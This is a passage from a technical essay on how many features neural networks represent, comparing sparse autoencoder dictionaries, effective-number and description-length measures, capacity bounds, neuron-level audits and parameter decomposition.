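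Chance may account for some of the roughly 30% of latents that did not persist. When the researchers trained a second Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents from a different random start, only 87% of the latents matched. At 32,768 latents, two runs matched on 54%, not much more than the 48% that persisted. The rest of the latents that did not persist may be composites that larger dictionaries break up. But the theory doesn't predict a particular percentage, because nobody knows the constant C. If only 20% had persisted, its supporters could have said that the guaranteed list was short and the other latents were composites.

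For the second prediction, the researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five selections of the text. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched from one selection to another. The median match for principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, was 1%, and the highest was 15%. One selection was the full collection, which overlaps with the others, so the higher figures may partly reflect shared text. Two of the pairs shared no datasets, and in those pairs too, the latents that matched tended to be common in both selections.

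Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because they have to be at right angles and two components with similar variance can rotate into each other after a small change in the data. Comparison with an embedding model with random weights would be a harder test, because it would show how much of the agreement comes from the text alone.

To test the third prediction, they used three hierarchies: the first letters of words, the continents and countries of cities, and the classification of living things from kingdom to genus. For each category, they chose the single latent that best identified it on half of the examples, then tested that latent on the other half. Average accuracy at every level was highest in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents, which also contained both parent and child for more pairs. They could reliably identify a city's continent from the latents only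 when the text included a question about it, so whether "Europe" is a feature of "Paris" depends on the question.

### How a parent vanishes and returns

In some cases, a parent concept was present in small dictionaries, weaker in medium ones, and present again in large ones. Peng and colleagues traced this for words that begin with "a". The table gives the share of words in each group that activated the dictionary's main latent for "a":

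| Dictionary size | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dictionary with 2,048 latents had separate ones for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the direction of each contained part of the direction for "a". The researchers call these composites of parent and child "molecules". In the largest dictionary, the parent again had its own latent, and so did each child.

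In the earlier calculation with pets, the parent never returned, because two latents for whole animals already rebuilt everything exactly. It can return if the strengths vary. Suppose that half of the animals are dogs and half are cats, and that the strengths of the pet direction and of the dog or cat direction each vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. The average squared errors are then:

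| Latents | Most active at once | Average error | Is any latent active on all pets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single latent | 1 | 0.221 | Yes |
| Whole dog; whole cat | 1 | 0.083 | No |
| Best two latents | 2 | 0.055 | Yes, both |
| Pet; dog direction; cat direction | 2 | 0 | Yes |

Moving from one latent to two removes the parent if only one latent can be active at a time, but if two can be active, the parent's pattern of activity never disappears. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues found that the dip went away when they raised the L0 of the smaller dictionaries to that of the largest ones. They conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from too low an L0. L0 had also risen from 32 to 128 in the original experiment, so the parent's return there can't be attributed to dictionary size alone.

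The same change also made the latents less similar. The latents for "a" and its two-letter prefixes had a median cosine similarity of 0.14 in the Gemini dictionary of 32,768 latents, and 0.01 in the one of 131,072. Composites that share a parent have similar directions, but separate features need not, so this is evidence that the composites had broken up into separate features. Bricken and colleagues had interpreted such clusters of similar latents as a sign of closely related true features. Peng and colleagues predict that the clusters in Anthropic's large dictionaries, such as the San Francisco landmarks near the Golden Gate Bridge, would also break up if more latents could be active.

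Leask and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from their work on GPT-2, where latents of a large dictionary decomposed into parts that resembled those of a small one. In the embedding models, latents of a small dictionary decomposed into those of a large one. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary had separate latents for these.

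We can't tell which set is more basic by decomposition, because with enough terms we can write either set of directions as sums of the other. A difference in L0 might explain the conflict. The GPT-2 dictionaries kept an L0 of around 43 at every large size. According to the atomic theory, that could be low enough to force them to learn composites. Retraining the largest GPT-2 dictionary with an L0 several times higher would test this.

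### Can discrete features make a circle?

Peng and colleagues argue that discrete features can produce feature manifolds if the features' strengths are correlated, so these manifolds need not rule out a list of separate features. They took 12 latents for months from the largest Gemini dictionary and recorded their strengths on all 366 dates of a leap year. They ignored the latents' directions and plotted only the strengths, in the few dimensions where these varied most, and the plot still showed the curve of the calendar. Eight latents for colours likewise reproduced the arrangement of 374 colours.

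A small calculation shows that separate month features produce a circle when neighbouring months overlap. If each month has a feature at right angles to the others, and the strength passes gradually from one month's feature to the next, the points follow a closed path through 12 dimensions. In the plane where they vary most, this path is a regular 12-sided figure. If every date instead activated only its own month's feature at full strength, the 12 points would all be equally far apart, and no plane would stand out.

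If the network had one continuous feature for the time of year, and the SAE covered it with 12 tiles, the tiles would overlap in the same way and their strengths would trace the same curve. The demonstration shows that manifolds are compatible with the atomic theory, but it is not evidence that the months are 12 atomic features rather than 12 pieces of one. The researchers also chose the latents and filtered the colours by looking at the results.

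Another difficulty is that the exact postulate can't hold for a circle centred on zero, because opposite points on the circle are opposite vectors. If Az = v and Az′ = −v, then A(z + z′) = 0, so a combination of at most 2K directions sums to zero, which the postulate rules out.

A circle can satisfy the postulate if all its points also share another component, which moves the circle away from zero. Three directions that form a triangle around the circle can then rebuild every point on it, but the triangle would work just as well turned by any angle. The three strengths depend on one another, so they are not rich, and nothing singles out one triangle as correct.

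### From embeddings to a total

Embedding models may be a favourable case, because each vector stands for a whole text and training rewards vectors that capture what the text is about. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the predictions next on the internal activation vectors of other models. A single K is also a strong assumption for whole texts, since the Gemini model's inputs ranged from one word to 10,000 characters.

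Even if atomic features exist, SAEs might not be able to find them all. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to K² to read back every combination of K features, while slower sparse optimisation methods need a number roughly proportional to K. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a simple cut-off. If K were 128, K² would be 16,384, several times the number of dimensions in either embedding model. The result is for the worst combinations and doesn't account for how the cut-off helps, so SAEs may do better on ordinary text.

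The two embedding models also shared some features. In the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, about 11,000 pairs of latents, or 8% of each dictionary, had closely correlated activity. About 27,000 pairs passed a looser test. What appears to be an earlier version of the work, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* (2026), listed such matches as a fourth prediction. Peng and colleagues now treat them as support for the bolder hypothesis that different models draw on one shared set of atomic features. M would then describe the world, or at least human writing, and each model would represent part of the shared set.

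The theory defines M, but the researchers don't estimate its value. The closest thing to an estimate is the number of persistent latents in the Gemini dictionaries, which was 303 at a size of 512, 2,974 at 4,096 and 15,881 at 32,768, and was still rising steeply at that last size. If every persistent latent were an atomic feature, M would be at least 15,881 for this model, but a composite would also persist if all the larger dictionaries learned it.

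## Can a number be computed without knowing the correct set?

Three approaches could give a number without first settling which list of features is correct. The first is to calculate an effective number of features, as ecologists sometimes do for the species in a forest. The effective number of species depends on how common each species is as well as on how many there are. If one species makes up nearly all the trees, the effective number is close to one, even if a few specimens of fifty other species grow there too. The second approach is to find the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activation vectors, and the third is to calculate how many features a layer of a given size could hold.

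### Weighting latents by use

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, apply the ecologists' formula to SAEs. They add up each latent's activity over a sample of inputs and divide it by the total activity of all latents, which gives latent i a share pᵢ. They then compute the entropy of the shares,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

and take F = e^H as the effective number of features. If n latents have equal shares, F is n. Unequal shares make F smaller, and a latent that is never active adds nothing.

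Four latents with shares of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ have an entropy of 1.21, so F is 3.36. If a larger dictionary splits the most active latent into two equal halves, the shares become ¼, ¼, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, and F rises to 4.76, although the network is the same. In general, splitting a latent with share p into equal halves multiplies F by 2^p, so splitting a rare latent barely changes F, while splitting every latent this way doubles it. F also depends on whether the dictionary uses separate latents or composites. If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, F is 6 with separate properties and 9 with composites.

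The formula belongs to a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give rare items. For the original four latents, counting them gives 4, the entropy gives 3.36, and dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares gives 2.91. Bereska and colleagues prefer the entropy for its role in compression theory. They interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. This is hard to accept literally, because four features need four dimensions for their directions to be at right angles, even if some of them rarely occur.

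Because F gives rare features little weight, it is also a poor guide to whether a list of features is complete. Adding a latent with one ten-millionth of the total activity to a dictionary with an F of 5,600 raises F by only about 0.005. A rare feature involved in deception could therefore be missing without noticeably changing F.

### Does the effective number level off?

Bereska and colleagues first tested F on 100 toy networks, each of which represented 20 artificial features with 5 neurons. They obtained reference values from the networks' weights, then trained SAEs with 40 latents and calculated F from the SAEs alone. The correlation with the reference values was 0.94. This is good evidence that F rises and falls with the amount of superposition, but not that its values are on the right scale, because a method that always returned twice the right number would have a correlation of 1.

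They then tested whether F keeps growing as the dictionary gets larger, as the measured length of a coastline does when the ruler gets shorter. The network received three groups of four bits and a signal that selected one group, and it had to determine whether that group contained an odd number of ones. The layer had 64 neurons, and the dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times that size. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionaries grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing over the whole range. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

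A weaker penalty lets F grow, even though the penalty rewards composites such as "blue square". This is likely because a weak penalty lets many latents stay slightly active on the same inputs, while a stronger one switches the redundant ones off.

Bereska and colleagues take the plateau as a sign that F reflects the network's structure. The plateau does show that F can stop depending on the dictionary size, whereas the number of latents in most of the earlier experiments kept depending on it. But F plateaus only under some penalties, and Dorrell showed that the number of active latents can level off at a value set by the penalty and the data. If we didn't already know a network's features, we would have no independent way to tell which penalties were appropriate.

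The method also gives a number for a real language model, Pythia-70M. Using published SAEs with 32,768 latents per layer, Bereska and colleagues found that about 21,000 latents were active in one layer and that F was 5,600. However, one of their chart captions gives a peak of 10,000 for what appears to be the same layer and describes it as 20 times the number of neurons. The layer has 512 neurons, so 10,000 is about 20 times that number, but 5,600 is only about 11 times. Bereska and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. F did stabilize after about 20,000 text samples, so it seems less sensitive to the amount of text sampled than a count of active latents.

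The best case for treating F as an actual count comes from small networks that reverse or sort short sequences. Some had weights compiled from a human-written program, and others learned the task by training. F was 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting in both kinds of network, and performance fell when researchers compressed the networks into fewer than F dimensions. However, these networks showed no superposition, so counting the dimensions they needed would have given much the same answer.

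For other networks, Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only for comparisons under identical settings, because changing the SAE shifts all the values. Such comparisons can still be informative. For example, F dropped sharply when a network learning modular arithmetic stopped memorising examples and began to generalise. Training image classifiers to resist misleading changes to their inputs raised F on simple tasks and lowered it on harder ones. In each case, we know that F changed, but not how many features the network had before or after.

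They also suggest correcting for splitting by merging latents that always occur together. This would miss the most familiar kind of splitting, in which the narrower latents are rarely active on the same token, such as one latent for letters in base64 text and another for digits.

### The shortest description

Suppose we want to send a network's activation vectors to someone who will accept a fixed amount of error. We could send an SAE's dictionary once and then, for each vector, list the active latents and their strengths. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) apply the minimum description length principle and propose choosing the SAE that needs the fewest bits to do this.

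For one vector, the number of bits is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂N)

where B is the number of bits for each strength and log₂N is the number needed to name one of N latents. A larger dictionary can usually reach the same error with fewer active latents, but each name takes more bits. The total can therefore be lowest at an intermediate size.

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, using 7 bits per strength:

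| What we send | Latents in the dictionary | Numbers per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents of a published SAE | 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 |
| The activation vector itself | none | 768 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | about 10⁶⁰² | 1 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row because it multiplies the length of the name by B, whereas the formula adds B. The SAE needs the fewest bits either way. The paper notes that the comparison slightly favours the SAE, since it reconstructs only 93% of the variance and the other two methods are exact.

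Counting bits therefore rules out the useless infinite dictionary, even though it has the lowest possible L0. A dictionary with one latent for every vector in a particular sample is harder to rule out. If the sample has a billion tokens, naming a latent takes only 30 bits and giving its strength takes another 7, for a total of 37 bits per vector. To rule this dictionary out, we also have to count the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. Each latent's direction is a list of 768 numbers, so at the same precision it takes 5,376 bits, as many as the original vector. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the number of bits for the dictionary as fixed and therefore negligible for large samples, which is reasonable only if the dictionary doesn't grow with the sample.

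Their experiment tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits rather than a network's activation vectors. They trained SAEs of many sizes to reach the same error and rounded the strengths to about 5 bits, which hardly changed the error. The widest dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits from the collection, and the narrowest had latents that looked like small fragments or blurred patterns. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

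This result is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to divide up digits, and the method found them without any prior information about strokes. Ayonrinde and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on synthetic data, in which related information measures "bounced" at dictionary sizes with the correct number of features. So when a correct number exists, counting bits may find it.

### What the shortest description depends on

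The amount of data can change which dictionary is best. In the coloured shapes example, with a layer of 768 dimensions and 7 bits for every number, the simple formula gives 2 × (7 + log₂6) = 19.2 bits per input for the six separate latents and 7 + log₂9 = 10.2 bits for the nine composites. The composites use 9 fewer bits per input, but their three extra directions add 16,128 bits to the dictionary. The six latents therefore give the shorter total description for samples of fewer than 1,792 inputs, and the nine composites give the shorter one for larger samples.

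Precision matters as well. Suppose that a dictionary of 1,000 latents with an L0 of 20 and one of a million latents with an L0 of 12 have the same error, and that we ignore the cost of the dictionaries:

| Bits per strength | 1,000 latents, L0 of 20 | 1 million latents, L0 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 279 bits | 287 bits |
| 7 | 339 bits | 323 bits |

Storing each strength with three more bits makes the best dictionary a thousand times larger. Ayonrinde and colleagues let the permitted error determine the precision by rounding the strengths as coarsely as that error allows, but someone still has to choose the permitted error.

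A less obvious choice is the code, the system for turning active latents into bits. Suppose we agree in advance that every coloured shape has exactly one colour and one shape, always at strength 1. Naming a colour and then a shape takes log₂3 + log₂3 bits, which equals log₂9, the number of bits needed to name a composite. The composites no longer shorten the encoding of the data, so the six latents give the shorter total description for a sample of any size.

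Ayonrinde and colleagues use a code that treats each latent separately, and they work out when it favours a composite. Suppose that features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, always at the same strength. We could use two latents, one for each feature, or three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together:

| A and B occur together on | Bits with two latents | Bits with three latents |
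|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs, as if by chance | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Three latents have the lower L0 in both cases, so sparsity always favours the composite. Description length favours it only when A and B occur together often, which gives a principled rule for when a word like "sidewalktree" is worth having. However, the rule depends on how often the features occur together in the text, so it could favour a composite even if the network stores and uses A and B separately.

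A code that accounted for the correlation between A and B would need about 0.68 bits in the second case with either dictionary, so the smaller dictionary would be preferred. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat latents separately because people can understand a long list only if they can understand its items one at a time. The chosen dictionary size therefore depends partly on what makes an explanation useful to people.

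Other researchers penalize the size of the dictionary during training. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes a loss that adds a penalty for each latent, equal to its greatest strength on any input. A latent that is never active adds no penalty, so training can settle on fewer latents than the maximum. With more data, the total error and the total penalty on the latents' strengths grow, but the penalty on each latent's greatest strength need not, so adding a latent is more likely to lower the loss.

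The shortest description may not consist of latents, as Fel and colleagues found with their blocks of directions for DINOv3. Description length can compare such different units on one scale, which a count of latents cannot do. The result is the shortest description that researchers have tried for a given sample, error and code.

### How many features could a layer hold?

We can also ask how many features would fit in a layer, which doesn't require training a dictionary. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) considers a layer with d dimensions that stores M features as a sum of directions. At most K features are present at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. A linear readout projects the activation vector onto one fixed reading direction per feature. The paper studies how large d must be for this readout to recover every strength to within an error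 of ε, for every possible combination of up to K features.

They first show that random directions work if the layer is wide enough. If every pair of directions has a cosine similarity below ε/K, then K features together disturb each reading by less than ε. Their proof implies that random directions can meet this condition when d is about 4K² ln M/ε².

A slower method, sparse decoding, searches for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that reproduces the vector. It can recover the strengths exactly when d is a constant times K ln(M/K), if the directions are suitable. The table shows how much the requirements differ:

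| Features stored | Present at once | Error allowed in linear readout | Dimensions sufficient for linear readout | K ln(M/K), for sparse decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 0.5 | 22,000 | 115 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 0.5 | 33,000 | 184 |
| 1 million | 10 | 0.1 | 553,000 | 115 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.5 | 1 million | 921 |

An error just under 0.5 is small enough to distinguish a feature at strength 1 from an absent one. Storing a thousand times as many features requires only about 50% more dimensions, but reducing the error to a fifth requires 25 times as many dimensions. In the last row, the formula gives 2.2 million, so giving each feature its own dimension takes fewer dimensions. The figures for sparse decoding still need to be multiplied by the constant, which the theorem does not specify.

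A better arrangement of directions can't help linear readout much. Garg and colleagues prove that d must be at least on the order of (K²/log K) × log(M/K), even if each feature is stored and read along different directions. The proof uses a table of how strongly each reading direction responds to each stored feature. If d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/K. Some reading direction must then pick up more than ε/K of interference from each of at least 2K other features. For at least K of those features, the interference has the same sign, so when those K occur together, the total exceeds ε.

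Adding an offset and a cut-off such as ReLU, as an SAE's encoder does, doesn't change this requirement much for features that are either present or absent. This is consistent with the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, in which a ReLU decoder read two features from one dimension almost perfectly. That decoder fails when both features are present, which is rare enough to have little effect on its average accuracy. Garg and colleagues require a decoder to work in that case too.

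They also show that different features can have almost parallel storing directions, with a cosine similarity as close to 1 as we like, and still all be recovered by linear readout if the layer is wide enough. A count of distinct directions that treats latents as the same whenever their similarity exceeds 0.7 could therefore merge features that the next layer can read separately. This can't happen if the storing and reading directions all have a length close to 1 and the permitted error is small.

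### Why a limit is not a count

We can also solve the formula for the number of features a layer could hold using random directions. For a layer with 12,288 dimensions, five features present at once and a permitted error of 0.5, that number is about 2 × 10¹³. Halving the permitted error or doubling the number of features present at once reduces it to about 2,200, fewer than the 12,288 that directions at right angles would allow. These figures are guarantees for one construction. The true maximum may be higher, but it is also extremely sensitive to the permitted error and the number of features present at once.

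If we allow any decoder, the limit becomes even less useful. Shi and colleagues note that a layer with unlimited precision can distinguish any number of messages. With limited precision, the limit is finite. A layer with 4,096 dimensions and 256 distinguishable values in each can carry 32,768 bits, enough to specify any 100 features from a list of about 10¹⁰⁰.

A trained network could also exceed the limit for linear readout, because that limit applies only if every combination of features must be readable. Real text contains a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and a network might tolerate errors on the rest. Most importantly, capacity depends on the size of the layer and on what we require of the decoder, so an untrained network with a layer of the same size would have the same capacity.

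### Storing features and computing them

A network has to compute features as well as store them, which puts a much lower limit on how many it can have. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers an architecture that can perform any task in a large family with the right weights. In one family, each task is to rearrange the features in a particular way, so that feature 1 in the input might become feature 7 in the output. There are M! ways to rearrange M features, and each needs different weights, so specifying the weights takes at least log₂(M!) bits.

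Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons in a layer and one 10,000-by-10,000 table of weights, with 8 bits per weight. The weights contain 800 million bits, which is enough to specify any rearrangement of up to about 34 million features. With 16 bits per weight, the limit would be about 65 million. The earlier formula implies that the same 10,000 dimensions could store around 10⁶⁸ features if only two were present at once and the permitted error was 0.5.

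In general, Adler and Shavit find that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features in such families. The limit also applies to networks that check, for each of many chosen pairs of features, whether both are present. It holds even if the network makes mistakes on a fixed share of the test inputs, as long as that share is below one half. They designed networks that come close to the limit, and conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes.

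I think that conclusion is too strong for a trained network, which has to perform only one task.

Shi and colleagues point out that the limit applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in the family, and that a particular task may need far fewer resources. For example, leaving every feature in place is one of the M! rearrangements, but it takes no computation. In a less trivial example, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that uses about M^(2/3) neurons to compute, for every pair of M input features, whether both are present. With a million inputs, that is roughly 10,000 neurons for 500 billion pairs. An architecture that had to compute any chosen list of that many pairs, in any order, would need about 700,000 neurons. Both neuron counts leave out logarithmic factors, which can be large in practice.

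Whether those 500 billion outputs are all features depends on the definition of a feature, since random weights can make such pairs readable too. If we count them all, the number of parameters is a poor estimate of the number of features.

The limit could still rule out some claims about networks that must compute arbitrary sets of features. By the same calculation, specifying any rearrangement of a billion features, the total that Olah's argument suggested, takes about 3.6 billion weights of 8 bits each. Large language models have many more weights than that, so the limit is consistent with a billion features, but also with only ten thousand.

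## Would counting neurons or weight components settle it?

A network's architecture fixes its numbers of neurons and weights, so both can be counted exactly. A language model with four layers of 3,072 neurons has 12,288 neurons. But engineers choose this number before training, as they choose the size of a dictionary, so it doesn't depend on what the network learns. The number of neurons would equal the number of features only if each neuron stood for one feature. Most researchers came to reject that idea because of neurons like the one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

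### Were the classic examples misread?

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that interpretability researchers had given up on neurons too early. Some of the disputed evidence came from Cammarata's own work with Chris Olah. In 2019, they found a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back out, and the example helped introduce the idea of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published circuit of the same kind.

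The last layer of InceptionV1 had also seemed hopeless because almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that have since become standard, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't make the layer hard to interpret, but it doesn't show whether other networks use superposition.

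Neurons that respond to several features are not strong evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that they also appear when features are perpendicular to one another but not aligned with the neurons. For example, if a layer has two neurons and two perpendicular features, each at 45° to both neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only as many features as dimensions.

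For language models, Cammarata gives rough figures from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The models and tools have changed since then, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the neurons.

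Even if we accept these figures, the number of jobs differs from the number of neurons. A million neurons have two million poles. If 1.8 million poles have one job each and 140,000 have two, there are about 2.1 million jobs, not counting any jobs done by poles that nobody understands.

Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation we include. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations that looked unrelated turned out to predict that the next word was "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it used only earlier text. Many neurons seem to start responding to related inputs during training. A neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so we could count this as one thing or three.

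How specific the neurons are also depends on the size of the network. When Cammarata trained versions of the improved image network across a 300-fold range of sizes, small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car and large versions had neurons for specific kinds. Elhage and colleagues defined a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to. Cammarata's networks were easy to interpret at every size, but their neurons did not converge on one list of properties.

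### Dividing neurons into modes

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to define "one job" more precisely. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small blocks called experts. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

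They also tested how many neurons the model needs at once. In each layer, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. Like the L0 of an SAE, 320 is the number of units in use on one token, so it doesn't measure how many features the model has in total.

Another model used written descriptions of the neurons to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the test compared passages that activated the neuron with random text. A description such as "Colorado" could pass even if it left out something else that activates the neuron less often. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage from switching it off that a simulation could have repaired.

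Counting modes again requires a choice of grain, because someone has to decide how different two patterns must be to count as separate modes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts: questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and questions about who wrote one of the Gospels. This neuron has one function if we judge it by its output, but two if we judge it by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap look at outputs and find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, and that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what we treat as a single concept.

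A network may also represent things that don't have their own neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A list of neurons would then include the concepts the model uses to build a fact, but not the fact itself.

### Larger models use more neurons

The sparsity result came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, 17 of them dense, meaning that they have no experts and every token passes through all their neurons. For each model, the study measured how many neurons had to stay on for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%:

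| Family of dense models | Sizes in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose. An explanation of one token therefore involves more neurons as models grow, though this doesn't contradict the claim that individual neurons are easy to understand. The number also depends on the permitted rise in loss. The figure of 2.9% was the result of keeping 320 neurons in one model.

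inneratom-ai also found that the original test had left out the shared expert, a block that processes every token. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%, or 12% when the study ranked all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. Nobody has run that check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and there the choice of expert depends much less on the token. A test of the 90% figure is planned but not yet published.

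testingthewaters asks what text the Goodfire results came from, and suggests testing whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. That would be a more demanding test than telling a neuron's favourite passages from random ones.

Finally, neurons exist only in a model's MLP blocks, one of its two main kinds of component. Each block reads from and adds to the residual stream, an activation vector that has no neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects networks near full capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The four-layer model mentioned at the start has 12,288 neurons, which add their outputs to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Each neuron could represent a single feature,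 and the stream could still hold far more features than it has dimensions.

### Splitting the weights

Another approach is to count the parts of the computation. *Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weights into components so that the network needs only a few of them on any input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) motivates the method by arguing that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, it is natural to look for them there.

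In the version by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, each weight matrix W becomes a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The first subcomponent takes an activation vector x, computes the number v₁ · x, and outputs the vector u₁ multiplied by that number. If x is at right angles to v₁, the output is zero. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns.

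Training has three aims:

- The subcomponents should add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible should matter on each input. A second, trained network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1, and the loss includes a penalty on these values.
- Turning down the unimportant subcomponents, in any combination, should leave the output unchanged. Training multiplies each subcomponent by g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore stays fully on, and one with g = 0 can end up anywhere from off to fully on.

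Together, the first and third aims discourage the endless splitting seen in SAEs. For example, suppose a matrix copies two-dimensional vectors unchanged and its inputs lie on a circle. An SAE could divide the circle among more and more features. We might try six subcomponents here, each copying vectors along one of six evenly spaced axes. One subcomponent would be enough for an input on its axis, but the six add up to three times the original matrix. We could add others to subtract the excess, but the output would then be wrong whenever training turned those down. Two subcomponents along any pair of perpendicular axes satisfy all the conditions, so the conditions determine the number of subcomponents but not their directions.

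### Toy networks with a known answer

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested the method on the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions. They allowed 20 subcomponents for the matrix that stores the features. Five matched the five feature directions almost perfectly, and the other 15 shrank to nearly zero. When the researchers inserted a matrix that copies the two-dimensional vector, the method found two more subcomponents, as in the calculation above.

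In a harder case, a network with 50 neurons computed a simple function of each of 100 input features. The method split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per feature. It split the matrix leading out of them into 50, which the network used together whatever the input, so Bushnaq and colleagues treat them as one large component. The same small network therefore has several totals:

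| What we count | Number |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 50 |
| Features in the data | 100 |
| Subcomponents | 150 |
| Components, after grouping subcomponents that always work together | 101 |

Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure whether to expect one component or 100 for the outgoing matrix. An earlier method had found 100, but they think it was wrong because it needed the number of active components as a setting, and the value chosen was poor.

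The results of their own method also depend on how heavily it penalizes importance. When the penalty was too weak, a single feature made many subcomponents important. When it was too strong, the outgoing matrix split into about 100 subcomponents instead of 50. In later work, this splitting largely disappeared once the researchers fixed a flaw in the training procedure.

### A count that stays flat

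Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stronger version of the method to the four-layer language model, which has 67 million parameters. They turned down unimportant subcomponents at random and also trained against an adversary that searched for the most damaging combination of reductions. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 mattered at each position in a text.

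They then repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents allowed. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which are dictionaries similar to SAEs that approximate what an MLP block computes. The number of live latents in these grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. So the decomposition's count, unlike an SAE's, doesn't depend on how many units the researcher allows. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every other model they have decomposed, though all of these were small.

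The count still depends on other choices, such as the rule for when a subcomponent is "in use". The original decomposition has 9,972 subcomponents in use if the rule is an average importance above one millionth, but at most 7,000 if the rule is being active at least once per million tokens.

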